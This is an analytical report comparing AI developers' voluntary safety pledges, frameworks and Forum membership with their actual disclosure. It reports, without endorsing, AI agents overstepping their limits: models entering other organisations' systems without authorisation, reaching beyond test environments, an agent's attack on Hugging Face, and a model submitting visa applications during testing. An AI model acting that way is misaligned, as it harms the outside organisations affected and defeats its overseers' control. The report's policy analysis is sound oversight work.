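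Whether a consumer-facing company signed the White House commitments in 2023 is a fair indicator of how much it disclosed in 2025, but signing may simply reflect that the company was a large American developer.

### First on promises, below average on transparency

OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, but its 35 points in the 2025 transparency index were below the average of 41. IBM ranked seventh on the commitments and first in the index. Across the six companies with both scores, the rank correlation is about −0.25, so a company's overall score on the commitments does not usefully predict its transparency ranking.

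The main reason is that the two scores measure different things. On the White House commitments, OpenAI earned points for paying outsiders who find flaws, for an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models for testing, and for supporting work on society's greatest challenges. The White House asked for nothing on data, computing power and other inputs, which account for a third of the transparency index's points. OpenAI scored badly on most of the index outside the safety questions.

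OpenAI was also weaker on disclosure than its overall White House score suggests. It earned five of the seven points on the promise to report publicly, missing the two for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses, and 20 of the 23 points on the other seven promises. IBM earned six of the seven points for public reporting but only ten of the 23 on the other promises.

The public-reporting scores alone have a rank correlation of 0.80 with the 2025 transparency scores for the same six companies, and chance would produce a figure that high about one time in 30. Anthropic and IBM are near the top of both lists, and OpenAI and Meta are at the bottom. A company's record on its specific promise to publish predicted its later disclosure much better than its overall record of keeping promises did.

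The correlation is based on only six companies, and the two measures are not independent. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects, and the White House rubric borrows its method from the index. All six companies had signed the commitments, so the correlation reflects how well they kept them and cannot show whether signing made a difference.

IBM's scores also show how much a search of public documents can miss. Wang and colleagues gave IBM a zero for red-teaming at the end of 2024. A few months later, IBM answered the transparency index's questions in its own report and earned 21 of the 22 points on safety. Its model had changed from Granite 3.0 to Granite 3.3, and the questions were different, but some of the earlier zeros may have reflected a lack of public documents more than a lack of work.

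### Late and missing reports

Companies promised to report publicly on significant new models within the commitments' scope. The promise has no deadline, so a company can publish late without breaking it.

Three releases from 2025 show how companies handled this.

| Model | Signed in 2023? | Release | System or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
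| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Yes | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | No | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google said the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The White House text refers to public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones. Google was already offering the model to the public as its most intelligent yet, so it is hard to argue that the release was too minor to count.

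OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not have a separate system card. This defence fits the wording of the commitments better than Google's, since both versions exempt models that do not improve on the best available. It also leaves the company to decide which models are exempt. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, a more capable model, with a system card. This suggests that OpenAI was applying a rule about which models need a report, and had not simply stopped publishing them.

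xAI seems to have given no public reason for its delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said shortly after the release that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but for six weeks nobody outside could read the results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so it broke no promise to the White House.

The company that had not signed had the longest delay of the three cases, as would be expected if pledges improve disclosure. But these cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often companies publish late. In the broader transparency index, three of the six White House signatories reported the results of risk tests at release, compared with one of the seven other companies. A split at least that favourable to signatories would occur by chance about one time in five.

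### The accord of September 2026

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons for future commitments: governments should state exactly what counts as keeping a promise, fit promises to each company's role, and let the public verify the result. They suggest that one way to allow verification is for companies to publish a report six months after signing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave the government a chance to apply these lessons. All six signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

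Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies are to:

- monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment, including on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
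- give an independent committee of the board oversight of the whole arrangement.

The accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, and all six signatories work on advanced AI, so it suits them better than those commitments suited Palantir or Salesforce. It is also more specific about who should check a company's work. In 2023, companies promised to involve outside experts in testing their models but did not promise to have an auditor examine their controls.

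The accord, however, requires less public disclosure than the 2023 text, which required a public account of each significant model. The internal team and the auditor report to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers includes a report to the public. A company could comply fully and publish nothing, which would leave very little material for a scoring exercise like that of Wang and colleagues.

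The audits may also be hard to compare. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her company sells AI assurance services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. If each developer chooses its own auditor and keeps the findings private, outsiders will not know whether two clean audits mean the same thing.

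Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. No agreement of this kind required these disclosures. The accord calls for companies to prevent such access, but the four layers do not require them to tell the public when it happens.

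The government began to follow through in October. The first "action" of the White House's AI task force was to respond to an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Days later, the task force formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

On 3 December the signatories accepted dates for internal controls, the auditor and the board review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

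| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. Only the second step calls for an announcement, and a company can announce a process without disclosing what it has found through its controls. If the signatories followed the suggestion to report after six months, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

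## The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

Publishing was one of eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, and it became the main promise ten months later in Seoul. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced 16 signatories on 21 May 2024. They included the largest American developers, Zhipu of China (now called Z.ai), and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noticed additional Chinese companies on the official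 list.

An archive of AI policy documents holds the full text, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory has to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples;
- explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds;
- describe what it will do if a model reaches one;
- explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing its models and its adherence to the framework.

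Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. The thresholds must be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model has crossed them. Signatories also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the White House promises.

The text allows companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is too commercially sensitive to justify publishing. Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they tell the public and give reasons. The text names nobody to judge whether a company has complied.

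Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, on the day of the announcement, that the promise was more real than almost any other kind of commitment. He also complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid little attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

METR, a research non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, keeps a list of them. The table combines the December 2025 version of that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with later findings from the Future of Life Institute on Mistral and Z.ai. "By" before a month means the framework appeared no later than that month, judging from dated counts and the order of METR's list.

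| Signatory | Signed | Framework first published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | By May 2024 |
| Magic | Later | By September 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
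| Amazon | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final version August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Later | By March 2025 |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Only a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| IBM | May 2024 | Only a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
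| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Later | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | Later | None by December 2025 |

METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, which matches the last eight rows of the table.

The figure of 12 out of 20 overstates how well signing predicted publication, because some companies had a framework before they signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, and Magic almost certainly did too. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks that September and another 13 that had signed in Seoul. That makes 17 companies, but there were only 16 signatories at the time, so one of the four had not yet signed. It seems to have been Magic, which is fourth on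 METR's list and signed later.

Sixteen companies therefore signed without having a framework. Eight of them later published one, so their signatures predicted publication no better than a coin toss.

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. More than half of the 12 frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already counted all 12 that March. The number was still 12 in December, and no other signatory seems to have published a framework once the deadline had passed without consequences.

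Inflection AI is an awkward case because, when it signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the Paris summit. Mistral's position is less clear. It signed the EU code, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that the public cannot see, but an unpublished framework would not keep the promise to publish.

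It is harder to tell whether signatories published more often than other companies would have. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published, but two Chinese companies are a poor comparison group for the largest American developers. Every company on METR's list has now signed, though METR built the list around the Seoul commitments.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had left at least part of it unfulfilled.

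METR compared all 12 frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which common elements each includes. Three of these elements are central to the Seoul text: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The last column of the table gives the overall scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which contains the latest ratings by the non-profit SaferAI.

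| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
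| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all three elements. Cohere published on time but included none of them. Its framework focuses on risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and explicitly excludes AI systems that replicate themselves because Cohere considers the research on them too immature.

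METR records whether a framework includes an element, which is little guide to how firm the commitment is. It marks xAI's framework as including a halt to deployment, but xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system under certain conditions. Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for such wording.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Meta scored 75% because it describes specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic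 damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage could hardly be better. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, usually with a quotation, so that readers can challenge the scores.

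The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four groups. SaferAI's previous round, earlier in 2025, had given the leading companies similar scores, with 35% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Current practice at AI companies may be a fairer comparison, and a framework that copied the best-scoring company on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

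The gap between the median and this composite is widest for governance (20% versus 75%) and narrowest for risk analysis (17% versus 39%). Companies could borrow much of what they lack in governance, such as internal audit, from banks or airlines, but the methods they need for risk analysis may not exist yet.

The commonest gaps include:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored 10%.
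- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against a model escaping human control was 6%. Most companies describe research they hope to do.
- **Internal checks.** Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight on having an executive responsible for risk.
- **Outside evaluators.** No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

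The last gap matters most for disclosure because a company can invite outsiders to test a model and still decide what the public learns from the results.

SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and leaving out G42 would not change the median. But G42 supplies the best score on several governance criteria, so some of the 54% reflects SaferAI's own advice.

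SaferAI's ranking also depends on its decision to score only frameworks. It put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which counts research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues reward firm written promises. They suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

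### A vague threshold and a measurable one

Both of these thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research.

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months |
| Baseline | Not specified | 2024 |
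| Size of the change | Not specified | Five times faster |
| Duration | Not specified | Several months |

An outsider who knew that a comparable improvement had taken 20 weeks in 2024 could say that four weeks would meet OpenAI's standard for speed. People could still argue about what counts as a generation and how long "several months" is, and OpenAI has the best data on both, but they would be arguing about facts. Under Google DeepMind's wording, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

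Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was more precise, giving the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The less precise wording makes it harder to meet the Seoul requirement that people can assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Vague thresholds are also common among other companies. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

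### Promising to disclose and disclosing

The 2025 transparency index covers eight of the 20 signatories and five companies that had not signed. The signatories averaged 39.9 points, slightly less than the non-signatories' 42.0. Two of the non-signatories, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and companies that do so scored well whether or not they had made pledges. Among companies with consumer apps, signatories averaged 30.8 points and non-signatories 24.0. Across all 13 companies, signatories averaged 12.0 on the index's 22 safety indicators, compared with 7.4 for non-signatories. Companies that signed in Seoul therefore disclosed somewhat more about safety, but not more overall.

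Publishing a framework did not indicate a high score either. The six companies in the index that had published one averaged 34.3. IBM and Mistral, which both broke the promise, finished near opposite ends of the ranking.

Those six companies' promises can be compared with their disclosures. The second column of figures is SaferAI's score for commitments to report on risks to the public.

| Company | Whole framework | Promise to report publicly | Transparency index | Safety indicators (of 22) |
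|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 46 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 35 | 17 |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 31 | 7 |
| Google | 20% | 25% | 41 | 11 |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 39 | 14 |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | 14 | 2 |

The overall framework score has a rank correlation of 0.54 with the transparency index and 0.71 with its safety indicators. Correlations at least that high would occur by chance about one time in seven and one time in 15, respectively. The promise to report publicly has lower correlations, −0.22 and 0.28. Google promised the least but disclosed the second most, while xAI promised as much as Anthropic and disclosed the least.

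These correlations are not forecasts, because some of the frameworks were published after the disclosures. xAI, for example, published its final version after the research for the 2025 index. Still, the companies' promises about disclosure would have been little help in judging how much they disclose.

### Keeping to a framework

The hardest of the three tests to apply is whether a company follows its framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies do what their frameworks say, and acknowledge that they may have overrated companies that write good frameworks but don't follow them.

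Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although its tests were inconclusive, looks like a case of compliance.

xAI's late model card for Grok 4 looks like the opposite, because the company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework also set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

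The August version was looser in other ways. In February xAI committed to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement, so it could hardly break either commitment.

Readers also need to know who inside a company can stop a release. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. The institute credits Google DeepMind for extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and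 internal use. The company therefore covered more risks but committed to less on each.

### The retreat from pausing

The Seoul signatories promised not to build a model they could not make safe, and the promise has no exception for competition. Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index judged that four of them had weakened or abandoned their own versions of it.

| Company | Pledge | Condition or change |
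|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models if safeguards are not ready (version 2.2) | Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI | Halt development at its highest threshold until safeguards are sufficient | It may judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparison with competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Keep risks acceptable through safeguards tied to thresholds | Version 3.0 lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose |
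| Meta | Stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | The threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its earlier pledge was among the firmest. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic could already lower its requirements if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because it reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under version 3.0, Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

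The argument for these conditions is that if one company stops alone, a competitor may build the dangerous model anyway, and the world could be worse off if that competitor has weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly said that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with less stringent safeguards.

Critics reply that each company's standard then depends on everyone else's. If one developer lowers its safeguards, the others can lower theirs while still technically complying with their frameworks, and the first can then cite their lower safeguards to justify its own. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called this a "moving goalpost", and the panel criticized it for undermining frameworks across the industry. Axios read the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it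 with anything durable.

The companies still support pausing in principle. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three would require several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute objects that the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

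In Seoul, American, Chinese, European and Emirati developers all promised not to build models they could not make safe. That was already part of what the companies now ask for, but the developers did not agree on common thresholds or any means of verification. Critics can say that the companies walked away from a joint promise, and the companies can say that eight of their fellow signatories never published the document they were supposed to write on how they would keep it.

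### Revising a promise in public

Anthropic may have complied with the Seoul text while abandoning one of its central ideas. The text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its framework at length, but they found no clear justification for the looser wording in Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. Anthropic therefore kept this part of the agreement better than the other two companies, although its retreat was the most conspicuous and they changed their frameworks more quietly.

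Judged only as disclosure, an explained revision is good because it tells readers what the company will no longer do and gives them reasons they can dispute. If a company rewords a threshold without comment, readers have to compare the two versions line by line and guess whether the company has learned something or lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues recommend a change log with reasons, which would take a company very little work.

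Criticizing companies for openly revising their promises can encourage them to be vague, because a company can avoid the bad headlines that come with withdrawing a precise promise by never making one. California's SB 53, under which large developers can be fined for violating their own frameworks, adds to this incentive. Reviewers can counter it by marking down vague promises from the start, as SaferAI does.

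The timing of a revision matters as much as the explanation. A company that changes a threshold well before any model approaches it may be correcting a mistake, but if it makes the change after a model has crossed the threshold, as xAI did, readers have reason to suspect that the model's result led to the change, whatever explanation the company gives.

Someone who relied on version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework to predict what the company would do in a race with competitors would have been wrong within a year. Anthropic's openness about withdrawing the promise does not make the promise a better predictor. Frameworks change too often to support long forecasts. By June 2026, four months after version 3.0, METR was listing version 3.1.

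## Membership of the Frontier Model Forum

The evidence is mixed on whether membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a better guide to disclosure than signing a pledge. It could be, because a company that joins has to meet admission criteria, pay fees and take part in the Forum's work, which is more than a pledge requires. Members kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework more reliably than other signatories, but they don't clearly score higher on the transparency index. In 2026 members also differed by weeks in how quickly they told the public that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems.

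### Who belongs and how to join

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit business association that deals with the risks of the most advanced AI models, mainly chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good practices and supporting standards, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments, universities and civil society share information. The Forum does not lobby. Member companies fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it.

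Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six members in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to create a second body, for AI safety standards and without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

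The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, which is undated, sets out the conditions for joining. A company has to:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these assessments could delay or suspend a release;
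- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by outsiders;
- commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and helping to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

Only the second condition requires a company to publish anything, namely guidelines. None of the conditions mentions system cards, test results or deadlines for publishing them.

The second condition also seems looser than the Seoul promise. Microsoft helped found the Forum in July 2023 but published its safety framework more than a year later. As a founder, Microsoft may not have had to meet the criteria, or shorter guidelines may have been enough to meet them.

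Under its capability condition, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be roughly a year behind the leader and still qualify, but one that specialises in small, cheap models probably doesn't. IBM, which spent about $10 million on its flagship model, may be outside the Forum for this reason alone. xAI and Mistral may have fallen short on another condition, or may never have applied. A company's absence from the list is weak evidence about how seriously it takes safety.

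### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. The Forum's founding mandate also covered sharing with governments and others, but the agreement is about voluntary sharing between member companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides the information into three kinds:

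- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its rules.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the information had helped them make their models safer. Outsiders can't check this because only members can see the information.

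Outsiders can't read the members' full agreement. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that they therefore can't tell how members will enforce it, if at all. The commenter also sees an advantage in private channels, because a company might show a competitor sensitive safety research that it would not publish. If so, the Forum could make models safer without making its members more transparent.

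In April 2026 it became public that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies have a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but also an obvious commercial interest. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

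A brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how developers might also inform governments. A company could voluntarily tell an agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company informs the authorities within a set time after something has gone wrong. Both practices give information to people who can act on it, and a company can do both without telling the public.

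### Five members in the middle

Wan and colleagues scored five of the six members in the 2025 transparency index and concluded that all five fall in the middle.

| Group | Companies | Average | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 38.4 | 39 | 31 | 46 |
| Non-members | 8 | 42.1 | 29 | 14 | 95 |
| Non-members without IBM | 7 | 34.6 | 26 | 14 | 72 |

Members score about four points lower than other companies on average, but about four points higher if IBM is left out. Members have the higher median with or without IBM. So whether members disclose more than other companies depends on how much weight one gives to IBM's exceptional score.

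Wan and colleagues rank the five members fourth to eighth, but Meta is ninth by their published scores, one point behind DeepSeek. Even so, five companies picked at random from the 13 would all fall within six consecutive places only about one time in 31.

Knowing that a company is a member narrows the range of likely scores but doesn't raise the expected score. Guessing 38 for every member would have been off by about four points on average, compared with about 27 points for guessing 42 for every non-member.

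Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to stand out for transparency. This fits the 2025 table but fits the 2024 table less well. Among the nine companies scored in both years, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon took the bottom four places in 2024. None of them raised its score in 2025, but they moved towards the middle because four newcomers scored lower than they did and Mistral's score fell sharply.

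Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for the more suspicious explanation that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although they think it may coordinate how members fulfil their voluntary commitments to governments.

The results for individual indicators also count against close coordination. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. But Meta matched no other member on more than 68, while it matched two nonmembers, Alibaba and xAI, on 75 each. Some of Meta's similarity to those two comes from low scores, because low-scoring companies agree on many indicators where both get zero. Still, coordination should have made Meta's results more like those of the other members.

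Membership is also hard to separate from the kind of company that joins. Among companies with consumer apps, members lead non-members by 17 points, the same gap as for the White House commitments, because the members and the signatories in this group are the same companies. Among the four developers that sell mainly to businesses, Amazon is the only member and scored 39, while the other three averaged 77.7.

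IBM is the only company in the index that signed the White House commitments but does not belong to the Forum. Signatories lead non-signatories by 13 points, while Forum members trail non-members by four. Moving IBM from the first group to the second is enough to produce this change.

### More on safeguards, less on inputs

The averages by topic differ more than the totals do. Each percentage in the table is the share of available points a group earned.

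| Topic | Indicators | Members | Non-members | Non-members without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 23% | 35% | 26% |
| Computing power | 9 | 9% | 36% | 27% |
| Risks | 5 | 40% | 28% | 17% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 51% | 38% | 29% |
| Protections for those who build on the model | 5 | 96% | 63% | 57% |

The last four topics make up the 22 indicators that deal mainly with safety. Members averaged 13.0 points on them and non-members 8.5. On the other 78 indicators, members averaged 25.4 and non-members 33.6. The difference on the safety indicators is the best evidence in the index that membership is associated with better disclosure about safety, which is the Forum's focus.

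The members' lead on risks is less impressive than the percentages suggest, because it amounts to 0.6 of a point per company and the members' scores vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI earned three of the five points, Amazon earned two, and Google and Meta earned one each. The non-members' average is low mainly because Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned nothing. Two other non-members did well. IBM earned all five points, more than any member, and AI21 Labs earned three.

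Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to company size. They find that smaller developers tend to be more willing to describe how they built a model, while the Forum's members can spend more on writing policies on its use.

Without IBM, the non-members' lead on data acquisition falls from 12 percentage points to three. The gap on computing power is more robust. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine points on that topic, Amazon and Google each earned one for naming who supplies their computing power, and Meta earned two. Companies also have commercial reasons, unrelated to the Forum, for keeping details of their computing power secret.

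### The missing founder

Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 index, so one of the Forum's four founders has no score.

Microsoft has no score in the transparency index. It would have needed about 61 points to bring the members' average up to that of the non-members, 15 points more than any other member scored. There is little reason to expect such a lead, since Microsoft tied for the lowest score among members both on public reporting under the White House commitments and in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks. However, these measures cover different subjects from the index, so they can't replace the missing score.

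Microsoft refused to write a report, but four of the six members that the researchers approached agreed, compared with three of the 17 non-members. If membership made no difference, a split at least this favourable to members would occur about one time in 22. Members therefore seem more willing to answer questions about transparency, although Google, Meta and OpenAI then acknowledged or left gaps on most of the 100 indicators.

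The refusal also qualifies the idea that members want to avoid low rankings. A company can avoid a low ranking by disclosing more, but it may also be able to do so by declining to participate, although Anthropic declined and was still scored.

### Frameworks and safety grades

Membership is a better predictor of whether companies publish safety frameworks. All six members published the framework they had promised in Seoul, compared with six of the 14 other signatories.

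Three members already had frameworks when they signed, so the companies that signed without one provide a better test. The three members in this group, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. Of the 13 non-members in the group, only five ever did. If membership made no difference, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three members would be among the eight companies that published.

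This result may partly reflect the Forum's own rules, which require a company to publish guidelines on risk before it can join. Membership is still just as useful as a sign that a framework exists, but the rule makes it harder to tell whether the Forum changes companies' behaviour or just admits those that were already likely to publish.

Members' frameworks also scored higher in SaferAI's ratings. The six from members averaged 24%, and the six from non-members averaged 14%. But G42, a non-member that SaferAI had advised, outscored four of the six members.

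The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades four Forum members, but not Amazon or Microsoft. In the Summer 2026 edition, those four took the top four places among nine companies. Four companies chosen at random from the nine would match the top four one time in 126. The result is less stable than that probability implies, because Meta was sixth in the previous edition and its latest score is closer to that of Z.ai, in fifth place, than to Google DeepMind's in third.

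### How quickly members reported bad news

In 2026, AI agents from four members entered the systems of outside organisations during security tests. No index had included questions about these incidents beforehand, and the companies had no commercial reason to publicise them. How well the companies disclosed them is therefore a better test of candour than a report that a company writes for researchers.

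OpenAI's incident was the first to become public. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own, and said so publicly the next day.

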